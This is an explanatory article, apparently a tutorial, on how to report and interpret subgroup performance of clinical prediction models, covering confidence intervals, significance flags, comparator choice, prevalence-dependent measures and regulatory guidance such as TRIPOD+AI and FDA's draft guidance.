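# Subgroup performance of clinical prediction models: confidence intervals, flags and when a gap is real

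## What a subgroup results table contains and who asks for one

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk from data such as age, blood results or an X-ray image. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now, for example a 30% chance that a cough is caused by pneumonia. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a later event, for example a 4% chance of death within 28 days of heart surgery. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to refer, test or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) reports that thousands of new models are produced each year, and that at least 731 studies of covid-19 models came from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

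Before anyone relies on a model, researchers should evaluate it by running it on patients whose data were not used to develop it and comparing its predictions with what those patients turned out to have. A subgroup is a part of the evaluation data defined by a characteristic of the patient or the recording, such as the patient's sex or the scanner used. A subgroup results table gives the model's results separately for each subgroup.

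A model can perform well on average but poorly in some groups, which is why the results are split. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, describe chest X-ray classifiers that missed disease in underserved patients, and a model for acute kidney injury that performed worse in women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. They also describe an algorithm for allocating care that underestimated how ill Black patients were, because its developers had used past health spending as a proxy for need and less had been spent on those patients.

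### Reading an invented table

Suppose a hospital evaluates a diagnostic model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. The evaluation data hold 2,000 patients, and 400 of them have pneumonia according to a panel of radiologists. The model gives each image a score, and a score above a fixed threshold counts as a positive prediction. Over all 2,000 patients the model finds 340 of the 400 cases. The hospital publishes these results for four subgroups:

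| Subgroup | Patients | Event count (patients with pneumonia) | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 960 | 180 | 82.8% | 76.6% to 87.6% |
| Men | 1,040 | 220 | 86.8% | 81.7% to 90.7% |
| Fixed X-ray machine | 1,700 | 320 | 88.1% | 84.1% to 91.2% |
| Portable X-ray machine | 300 | 80 | 72.5%* | 61.9% to 81.1% |

\* Lower than in all other patients, p < 0.05.

Every patient appears twice, once by sex and once by machine, so the rows are two ways of dividing the same 2,000 people.

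Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects. On the portable machine, it detected 58 of 80, or 72.5%. The other 220 patients on that machine do not have pneumonia and do not affect the figure. The number of patients used to calculate a measure is its event count, which for sensitivity is the number with the disease. To judge how reliable a row's sensitivity is, readers need this count rather than the total number of patients, which they tend to look at. One more detected case would raise the portable machine's sensitivity by 1.25 percentage points and the fixed machine's by 0.3.

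Another 80 pneumonia patients imaged on the same portable machine would give a somewhat different sensitivity by chance. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, about 5.0 percentage points for the portable machine and 1.8 for the fixed one.

A confidence interval expresses the chance error as a range around the result, very roughly two standard errors to either side. The limits in the table come from Wilson's method, which is more reliable than that rough rule in small groups. The "95%" means that if the hospital repeated the evaluation many times with fresh patients and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The portable machine's interval is 19 points wide, so the data are consistent with a true sensitivity of 65%, which many clinicians would find worrying, or of 80%. The fixed machine's interval is 7 points wide.

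The asterisk is a flag, which authors use to mark a subgroup whose result they say differs from that of a comparator group. Some use bold type or colour instead. Readers need to know the comparator to interpret the flag. In this table, the comparator is the complement, meaning everyone in the evaluation data who is not in the subgroup. For the portable machine, that is the 1,700 patients on the fixed machine. Other tables use a chosen reference group, such as men, or the whole sample.

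The flag is based on a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model truly did equally well in both groups. For the two machines, the gap is 15.6 points and the p-value is about 0.0005, so chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 2,000 evaluations. For women and men, the gap is 4.0 points and the p-value is 0.26, or roughly one evaluation in four. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant", so only the portable machine's row has an asterisk.

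The flag on the portable-machine row means only that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. The machine may not be the cause, because staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and pneumonia may be harder to see in those patients on any machine. The missing flag on the women's row is even weaker evidence, because with this many patients, a shortfall of four points is compatible with both no difference and a true shortfall of ten.

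### Other measures in the columns

Sensitivity covers only patients who have the disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease to whom the model correctly gives a negative prediction. If the invented model gives a negative prediction for 1,440 of the 1,600 patients without pneumonia, its specificity is 90%. The event count for specificity is the number of patients without the disease, so a subgroup with many patients but few who have the disease can have a precise estimate of specificity and a very uncertain estimate of sensitivity.

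Positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The invented model makes 500 positive predictions, of which 340 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 68%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. It would fall to 31% if 5% of patients had pneumonia instead of 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

All three measures are calculated at a single decision threshold. With a lower threshold, the model finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. The pair of sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold is called an operating point. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.94 means that the model ranks 94 of 100 such pairs correctly; random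 guessing would give 0.5. For yes-or-no outcomes, many authors call the AUROC the C-statistic.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, and calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. A model can have good discrimination and still underestimate every patient's risk. The O/E ratio, the observed number of events divided by the number the model predicted, can reveal this. If a prognostic model predicts 50 deaths among 1,000 heart surgery patients and 60 die, the ratio is 1.2, and the model underestimates risk in that group. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are correct on average, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

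### Who asks for subgroup results

The main reference for research papers is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model using regression or machine learning. It replaced a 2015 version. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) explains that item 23a calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals for the overall population and for key groups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. Item 21 calls for the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. The explanation of item 21 covers model development and evaluation and does not mention the rows of a subgroup table, but the same numbers belong there because, in the invented example, a reader who did not see the event count of 80 would think the portable machine's result rested on 300 patients.

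Several other items in the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* bear on whether the rows are comparable. Authors should state whether they cleaned and prepared the data, and assessed the outcome, in the same way across sociodemographic groups. If radiologists had used a more sensitive scan to confirm pneumonia in men than in women, the model's sensitivity in men and its sensitivity in women would measure different things. Authors who examined how performance varies between hospitals or countries should report that too.

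The STANDING Together recommendations, published by Alderman and colleagues, go further on comparing groups. The project drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries and produced 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. Dataset users should first identify the groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm, using the literature, clinical experts and people with experience of the condition. Under recommendation 2.2d, they should then report results for each of these groups with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, so that readers can compare the groups with each other and with the whole study population. If the data contain nobody from a group, the report should explain this.

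Recommendation 2.2e adds a search beyond the groups named in advance, including combinations such as young women. Such a search can uncover unexpected problems, but it also increases the number of comparisons and therefore the number of differences that arise by chance.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, including software. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers submit confidence intervals for all performance estimates and explain performance across important subgroups. These generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. If users can choose between several operating points, the subgroup results should cover each one.

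If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, FDA expects a statistically significant result, so the subgroup must be large enough to provide one. Without such a claim, the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate a required size for each subgroup, but should try to include reasonable numbers for the results to be meaningful. This is a sensible concession for rare groups, but it means that some figures in the table can be very uncertain.

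The draft's example describes a fictitious model that screens for "Disease X" from electrocardiograms, with 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease, and an overall sensitivity of 84%. The subgroup tables list each group's percentage of the sample, its sensitivity and its positive predictive value. The intervals are placeholders because the example is invented, and the tables have no event counts or flags. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the sample, which is 75 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the whole sample, the listed sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients. If the model found 13 of 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from 62% to 96%. A reader who skipped the interval could tell that the estimate was imprecise only from the group's small percentage of the sample.

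FDA also draws attention to patients who are missing from the table because the device rejected their recordings as too poor to analyze. These may be the difficult cases, so a device can look more accurate than another with the same diagnostic model just because it rejects more recordings. The draft recommends that manufacturers report the share of rejected cases and recalculate the results as if the model had failed on all of them. Rejections can affect some subgroups more than others. If the invented hospital's software discarded a tenth of the portable images and hardly any fixed ones, the true gap between the machines could be wider than 15.6 points.

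The draft guidance FDA issued in January 2025 is not binding, and the final version will also consist of recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that finalizing the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months. Until the guidance is final, manufacturers can work from the draft, but its wording on subgroups may still change.

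Hospitals in the United States have another source of information, but software vendors will soon no longer be required to provide it. The federal rule HTI-1 requires health record software that offers a predictive tool to give its users 31 "source attributes" in order to keep its certification. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), this requirement began in January 2025 and covers, among other things, the tool's known risks and limits, how its developers validated it and how well it performed. A new rule, HTI-5, removes the requirement, a change that Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes as the elimination of "AI model cards" for decision support. The text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology,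 sets the effective date at 60 days after publication. With publication on 28 October 2026, that is 27 December, and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027. Vendors will then be free to stop supplying any fairness information they had included in the source attributes.

Studies do not always publish the subgroup results requested of them. Collins and colleagues cite systematic reviews which found that studies of prediction models often left out key details and tended to overinterpret their findings. Sometimes authors lack the data to produce the table. A breakdown by ethnicity requires ethnicity in the records, and Alderman and colleagues describe health datasets that record demographic attributes poorly, with more gaps and errors for the groups that health services already reach least.

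### No agreed rule for calling two subgroups different

The TRIPOD+AI checklist, the STANDING Together recommendations and FDA's recommendations on labelling, validation and statistical analysis all call for confidence intervals, but none explains how to decide whether a model performs differently in two subgroups. None names a test, a cut-off or a smallest difference that matters.

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* has an item for stating the criteria used to judge one model superior to another, but no matching item for comparing one model's performance in two groups. Alderman and colleagues leave it to developers, evaluators and auditors to decide whether a disparity, or the uncertainty around it, warrants further investigation. That is defensible for recommendations meant to fit every disease and country, but it means that two careful auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same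 table without either breaking a recommendation.

FDA describes a decision procedure for a device's main result. The manufacturer sets a performance goal before the study, then checks whether the confidence limit meets it. In the Disease X example, the lower limit for sensitivity had to reach 75%, and it was 82.9%. This procedure compares a result with a fixed number and does not test whether two groups differ. The draft's requirement of statistical significance for subgroup claims does not provide such a test either, because it does not specify what the subgroup's result should be significantly different from.

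The choice of rule determines which subgroups are flagged. When the invented hospital compares each subgroup directly with all other patients, it flags only the portable machine. If it instead flagged every subgroup whose lower confidence limit falls below a goal of 80%, it would flag women as well as the portable machine. The interval for women starts at 76.6%, but a difference from men as large as theirs arises by chance in one evaluation out of four. Under that rule, an asterisk means that the data do not yet establish a sensitivity of 80%, and a subgroup can receive one just because it is small.

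A third hospital might flag a subgroup when its interval does not overlap the whole sample's, but overlap is a poor guide to whether two results differ. The whole sample's interval runs from 81.2% to 88.2% and the portable machine's ends at 81.1%, so the portable machine is still flagged, by a margin of 0.1 percentage points. If the model had detected one more of the 80 portable cases, the intervals would overlap and the machine would not be flagged, even though the p-value for the difference between the machines would still be about 0.001.

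## Choosing the subgroups, the comparator and the measure in advance

Before applying any rule for flags, researchers decide which subgroups to list, what to compare each one with, and which measures to calculate. Any of these choices can produce or remove a flag, so researchers should write them down before they see results.

### Which subgroups to list

A characteristic belongs on the list if there is reason to think the model performs differently between its groups, or if worse performance would affect people who already get worse care. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, expect researchers to examine sex or gender, ethnic group and the centers that supplied the data, especially when samples are large. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a proposed audit procedure, add insurance, income, education and housing, because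 an audit limited to race and sex misses problems linked to access to care. Few manufacturers report this much. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI devices on the US market that found reporting on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of devices and any information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

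Age has no natural groups, so authors must choose cut points. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) split age at the median of its dataset, and Bissoto and colleagues split it at 60. A median split gives two groups of equal size, which helps precision, but the median has no clinical meaning and differs between datasets.

Two broad groups can also hide a problem. Suppose the invented hospital's model finds 24 of the 40 pneumonia cases in patients under 25, 290 of the 320 in patients aged 25 to 84, and 26 of the 40 in patients aged 85 or older. If the hospital splits age at 60, and 160 of the middle cases fall on each side, the model could find 170 of 200 cases in both halves. Sensitivity would then be 85% in both, although the model misses more than a third of cases at either end of the age range. Narrower bands would reveal this, but their estimates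 would be less precise. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with 200 cases and 5 points with 50. Sensible cut points follow changes in the disease or its treatment, and match those in earlier studies where possible.

Combining characteristics leaves even fewer cases in each subgroup. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so the hospital's 400 cases would average ten per combination. Including subgroups defined by only one or two characteristics brings the total to 89. Some combinations are still worth reporting. Roy and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which missed diagnoses were most frequent among people in several disadvantaged groups, and they specify three combinations in advance for their own audit.

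The subgroup analysis package *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics are combined. But a minimum number of patients may not be enough. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) required at least 100 people per group when they tested a model of reoffending among young people in Catalonia. That left 41 groups, and the uncertainty in the small ones made reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. For sensitivity, the minimum should apply to the number of events, since 100 patients with a 5% outcome frequency have only five events.

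The list has to be fixed in advance because a p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Someone who scans 89 rows and tests only the worst one has in effect made 89 comparisons and reported one. Sutariya and Petersen call this HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats the same habit in fairness audits as a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired p-value.

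*One Model Many Scores* (2023) tested how much a model's fairness score depends on how it is evaluated. The study used models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States, and scored each model's fairness by race from 0 (equal error rates) to 1 (completely unequal). Without changing the models, the researchers varied whether to merge all minority groups, whether to drop the smallest ones, and which part of the population to test. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model, and the researchers showed that an analyst could improve a model's score just by choosing among them, even with the same fairness measure. Chance probably adds to the variation, because one version of the score took the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data.

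*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends publishing protocols in advance to prevent this. Authors who fix their list of subgroups can still run the wider search that the STANDING Together recommendations call for, provided they report it separately and check its findings on new patients. The same conditions apply to subgroups found by an algorithm. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) reports that these subgroups change with the performance measure.

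### What to compare each subgroup with

Suppose a hospital divides its patients into six age bands. The number of tests depends on the comparator.

| Comparator | What the analyst tests | Tests for six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | Each group against all patients, including its own | 6 |
| Complement | Each group against the other five combined | 6 |
| Reference group | Five groups against one chosen group | 5 |
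| All pairs | Every group against every other | 15 |

Comparing a subgroup with the whole sample shrinks the gap, because the whole sample includes the subgroup. Readers often make this comparison first because the whole-sample result is the study's headline figure. For sensitivity, the gap to the whole sample equals the gap to the complement multiplied by the share of cases outside the subgroup, so the gap shrinks more when the subgroup has a larger share of the cases. The invented model's sensitivity on the portable X-ray machine is 15.6 points below its sensitivity on the fixed machine, but only 12.5 points below that for the whole sample. Its sensitivity on the fixed machine, which supplied 80% of the cases, is only 3.1 points above that for the whole sample. The shared patients also make the overlap rule less reliable.

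Using the complement avoids this and keeps all the data, but each row then has a different comparator, and one bad group affects the results for all the others. If a model finds 90% of cases in five of six equally large groups and 60% in the sixth, the sixth is 30 points below its complement. Each of the other five is 6 points above its own complement, which averages 84%. With enough patients, all six rows would be flagged although only one group is unusual.

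Comparing every group with a single reference group suits a definite question, such as whether a model performs as well with a new scanner as with the old one. Any chance error in the reference group's result affects every comparison, so that group needs a high event count. This favours the largest group, although for ethnicity that usually means treating the majority as the norm. Some researchers use the best-performing group instead, which is risky if they identify it from the same results. If six groups each had 100 cases and a true sensitivity of 80%, the highest observed sensitivity would average about 85% through chance alone.

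Comparing every pair of subgroups is the most thorough option, but it soon becomes unmanageable. It takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests for *k* groups, or 3,916 for the 89 subgroups above. Sutariya and Petersen reject it because correcting for so many tests would hide real differences. They also doubt that comparing, say, women with young women means much.

Petersen and colleagues prefer to report a confidence interval for each group, without the differences between groups, and let a clinical expert judge. Those intervals belong in every table, but an expert who reads across the rows is still comparing groups, without a stated comparator. The complement (everyone outside the subgroup) is a reasonable default comparator for a table used to screen many characteristics, and a reference group is better when the protocol specifies a particular pair of groups to compare.

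### Two meanings of "complement"

Bissoto and colleagues use "complement" for all patients outside the subgroup. Sutariya and Petersen use "complementary group" for patients who differ from the subgroup on every characteristic that defines it. The two groups are the same if the subgroup has one defining characteristic, such as women. For women under 25, the complementary group is only men aged 25 or over, while the complement also includes younger men and older women, as the invented pneumonia data show.

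| Group | Pneumonia cases | Cases found | Sensitivity | Everyone outside the subgroup | Different on every characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 25 | 20 | 12 | 60.0% | – | – |
| Women 25 or older | 160 | 137 | 85.6% | Included | Left out |
| Men under 25 | 20 | 12 | 60.0% | Included | Left out |
| Men 25 or older | 200 | 179 | 89.5% | Included | Included |

Sensitivity in young women is 26.3 percentage points lower than in everyone outside the subgroup (60.0% against 86.3%) and 29.5 points lower than in older men alone. The narrower comparator leaves out older women and young men, who share one characteristic with the subgroup and may share its problem too. It also leaves less data for the comparison. If three yes-or-no characteristics each split the patients evenly and independently, the patients who differ from a subgroup on all three make up an eighth of the sample,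 while everyone outside the subgroup makes up seven eighths.

Neither comparison shows that the model performs equally badly in young women and young men. Only the four separate rows show this. Authors who write "complement" should define it and give the comparator's event count.

### Measures that depend on prevalence or sample size

Subgroups differ in size and in prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. Petersen and colleagues therefore require a measure whose expected value doesn't depend on sample size and which can be compared between groups with different prevalence. Many familiar measures don't meet these requirements. In the following example, a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients.

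| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 30% |
| Patients with the disease: found / missed | 30 / 20 | 180 / 120 |
| Patients without it: correct negatives / false alarms | 855 / 95 | 630 / 70 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that are correct) | 88.5% | 81.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 24.0% | 72.0% |

The model looks better in group A by accuracy, but far better in group B by positive predictive value. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of patients with and without the disease, so in group A it mostly reflects the higher specificity. Positive predictive value is low in group A because only 50 patients have the disease, while the 950 healthy patients produce 95 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues consider predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity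 because a doctor knows the prediction before the outcome. Predictive values are therefore worth reporting, but a difference in them is not evidence that the model works less well in one group.

The precision-recall curve inherits the problem. It plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, and many authors report the area under it, the AUPRC, when an outcome is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, use this identity:

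precision = 1 − (share without the outcome × false positive rate) ÷ share with a positive prediction

The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so it is 0.10 in both groups. Precision is 1 − (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ 0.125 = 0.24 in group A and 1 − (0.70 × 0.10) ÷ 0.25 = 0.72 in group B. Precision differs in this way at every threshold, so the AUPRC differs too. Random guessing gives an AUPRC close to the prevalence, about 0.05 in group A and 0.30 in group B, but an AUROC of 0.5 in both.

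McDermott and colleagues advise against the AUPRC wherever fairness between groups matters. Their experiments are more about choosing a model than reporting its results. In simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, optimizing a model for AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group, and one optimization procedure worsened the ranking in the other group. On real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence. For rare outcomes, Petersen and colleagues prefer a rescaled version, the area under the precision-recall-gain curve. Sutariya and Petersen found that this area can be undefined in small samples with few events, such as many subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to abandon the AUROC for rare outcomes.

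Expected calibration error depends on sample size. It is calculated by sorting patients into bins by predicted risk and averaging the absolute differences between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, with larger bins given more weight. Because the differences are absolute, chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 20 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the observed frequency will miss 20% by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points for a bin of 2,000. A small subgroup therefore gets a worse score than a large one even when the model is equally well calibrated in both. Petersen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and proposed a corrected measure. The O/E ratio, which keeps the direction of the error, does not have this bias, and a calibration plot also shows calibration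 at low and high risks.

### Why the AUROC can be lower inside every subgroup

The AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence, but comparing a subgroup's AUROC with the whole sample's can still mislead. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a risk of 5% and everyone in group B a risk of 30%. It cannot rank patients within either group, so its AUROC in each is 0.50. Its AUROC across both groups is 0.72, because in about half of all pairs the patient with the disease comes from group B and the patient without it from group A. The AUROC for a single group excludes these easily ranked pairs.

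Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, studied suicide risk using 25.8 million mental health visits in seven US health systems. They expected AUROCs to be slightly lower on average within subgroups than in the full population, because sex, race and ethnicity are themselves associated with suicidal behavior. For attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, their best model had an AUROC of 0.858 overall, 0.865 in women and 0.843 in men. An attempt followed 0.71% of women's visits and 0.55% of men's.

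The men's AUROC is 0.015 lower than the whole sample's, partly because it excludes mixed pairs and partly because the model ranks men less well. The first effect is probably small here because the rates are close. The gap of 0.022 between men and women is easier to interpret, since neither figure includes mixed pairs. Age bands are harder to interpret because the complement of one band still contains five others, so it keeps many easy pairs of patients from different bands, which the single band lacks. When the grouping variable strongly predicts the outcome, a single reference group is a fairer comparator for the AUROC than the complement.

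### Reporting discrimination, calibration and the operating point together

A subgroup table should give the AUROC, a measure of calibration such as the O/E ratio, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinicians will use. A model can rank patients well but still give inaccurate risks. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model that assigns everyone the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

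The suicide-risk study shows how much an AUROC leaves out. At a threshold that flagged roughly the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk, the best model flagged 18.2% of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt, and 11.1% of the visits it flagged were followed by one. A simpler model had almost the same AUROC, 0.848, but overestimated risk by more in its highest-risk 1% of visits, where it predicted an average risk of 14.9% and the observed rate was 10.4%. In the best model's highest-risk 1%, the average predicted risk was 12.3% and the observed rate was 11.1%.

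In subgroups, each of the three results helps to explain the others. Suppose a model predicts half the true risk for every patient in one group. Halving the risks doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same, but the O/E ratio is 2. At a treatment threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 16% gets a prediction of 8% and no treatment, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. The AUROC alone would not reveal this problem. Readers who see only the sensitivity may conclude that the model cannot recognize the disease in this group, when correcting the predicted risks would solve the problem. Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern in chest X-rays, where racial groups had similar AUROCs but different operating points.

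Checking calibration also guards against the opposite mistake, which is to blame the model for a gap that comes from the mix of patients in each group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose make-up differs. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk, and the threshold is 10%. Among 1,000 younger patients, 900 have a risk of 4% and 100 a risk of 20%, so 20 of the 56 expected cases are above the threshold and sensitivity is 36%. Among 1,000 older patients, half have each risk, so 100 of the 120 expected cases are above the threshold and sensitivity is 83%. Specificity also differs, at 92% in the younger group and 55% in the older. Prevalence does not enter the arithmetic of sensitivity and specificity,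 as in the earlier example, but both can still change with the mix of risks in a group. Here the O/E ratio would be 1 in both groups and at both levels of risk, which is evidence that the model is not at fault.

Van Calster and colleagues give sensitivity and specificity a smaller role. The measures they consider essential are the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their harm, from the true positives. This is sound advice for judging whether a model is worth using, but net benefit is a poor measure for comparing subgroups. At a threshold of 10%, where one true positive is worth nine false alarms, net benefit is 0.019 in group A and 0.172 in group B, even though sensitivity and specificity are identical.

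In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) add a term for prevalence to net benefit, so that a group with more disease starts from a lower value. With a diabetes model, the value rose from 9,380 to 9,435 per 10,000 in Asian participants and from 9,801 to 9,808 in white participants. These values show how each group fares with and without the model, which matters for health policy, but most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in diabetes prevalence between the groups.

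When the measures give conflicting results, the clinical decision should determine which one takes priority. For a sepsis alarm, Roy and colleagues choose the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because a patient can die if the alarm comes late. The protocol should name the primary measure and its threshold so that authors cannot later switch to whichever measure shows the smallest gap.

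## Computing a confidence interval for each subgroup

Once the protocol has fixed the subgroups and measures, each result needs a confidence interval, and statistical software usually offers several methods for computing one. These methods differ in coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true value over repeated samples. If a 95% interval has only 70% coverage, it is usually too narrow, and readers will trust the result more than they should. Most methods agree when there are several hundred events, so the choice matters most in small subgroups.

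### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Each of these measures is a proportion, *x* correct results out of *n*, where *n* is the measure's event count. For positive predictive value, *n* is the number of positive predictions.

Introductory textbooks usually teach the Wald interval, where *p* = *x*/*n*:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model detects 9 of 10 cases, the standard error is 0.095 and the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, but the lower limit is the more serious problem because it makes the model look better than ten cases can justify. If the model detects all ten, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 1, even though a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would detect all ten cases in 35% of samples.

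Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, used simulation to measure the Wald interval's coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true value. The study is about programs that classify texts, but the arithmetic is the same for clinical models. With a true value of 95% and *n* = 10, coverage was 40%, because 60% of such samples contain no errors and give an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value. With *n* = 20, coverage was still only 66%.

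Wilson's method avoids this by working backwards from possible true values. For each one, it calculates the standard error that this true value would produce, and it keeps the value if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true sensitivity of 90% has a standard error above zero even when the observed sensitivity is 100%, so the interval cannot collapse. The limits are:

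(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)/(*n* + 3.84)

For 9 out of 10, the first part is 10.92/13.84 = 0.79 and the second is 1.96 × √1.86/13.84 = 0.19, which gives 0.60 to 0.98. The center is below the observed 0.90 because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. Their effect shrinks from large when *n* is 10 to very small when it is 1,000.

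The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the true value at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. If the model detects 0 of 5 cases, the upper limit is the solution to (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, which is *p* = 0.52. The lower limit is the true value at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. For *x* detected cases out of *n*, the spreadsheet formulas are BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) for the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*) for the upper. The first returns an error when *x* = 0, where the lower limit is 0, and the second returns an error when *x* = *n*, where the upper limit is 1.

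| Cases detected | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.43 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 58 of 80 (the portable X-ray machine) | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.61 to 0.82 |

With 80 cases, the three methods differ by about a percentage point. With five or ten, Wald is unusable.

Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall lower, and its minimum in Anglin's simulations was 89%, with *n* = 11 and a true value of 95%. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula. It is easy to calculate and its coverage never fell below 92.5%, but its upper limit can exceed 1, as it just does for 9 out of 10. Wilson is the better default for a published table,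 and Clopper-Pearson suits a safety claim where an interval that is too narrow would do more harm than one that is too wide.

Authors should print both limits, because a Wilson interval is not centered on the result and writing it as "±" hides this. Bissoto and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.10 ± 0.10 in one subgroup, which readers will take as 0 to 0.20. A model that detects 3 of 30 cases also has a sensitivity of 0.10, and its Wilson interval has a half-width of 0.11 but runs from 0.03 to 0.26. The true sensitivity in this example cannot be zero, because the model detected three cases.

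### AUROC

The AUROC is a proportion of pairs. A subgroup with 10 patients who have the outcome and 90 who don't has 900 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each patient belongs to many of them. Entering *n* = 900 in Wilson's formula would therefore give an interval that is far too narrow.

DeLong's method, published by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues in 1988, goes back to the patients. For each patient with the outcome, the analyst calculates the share of patients without it whom the model scores lower, counting ties as half. For each patient without the outcome, the analyst calculates the share of patients with it whom the model scores higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. How much the shares vary between patients determines the standard error:

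√(variance of the first set/number with the outcome + variance of the second set/number without it)

In an example subgroup, four patients with the outcome have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five without it have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. For each patient with the outcome, the share of patients without it who scored lower is 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. For each patient without the outcome, the share of patients with it who scored higher is 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets of shares average 0.85, which is the AUC. Their variances are 0.037 and 0.05, so the standard error is √(0.037/4 + 0.05/5) = 0.14. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.12.

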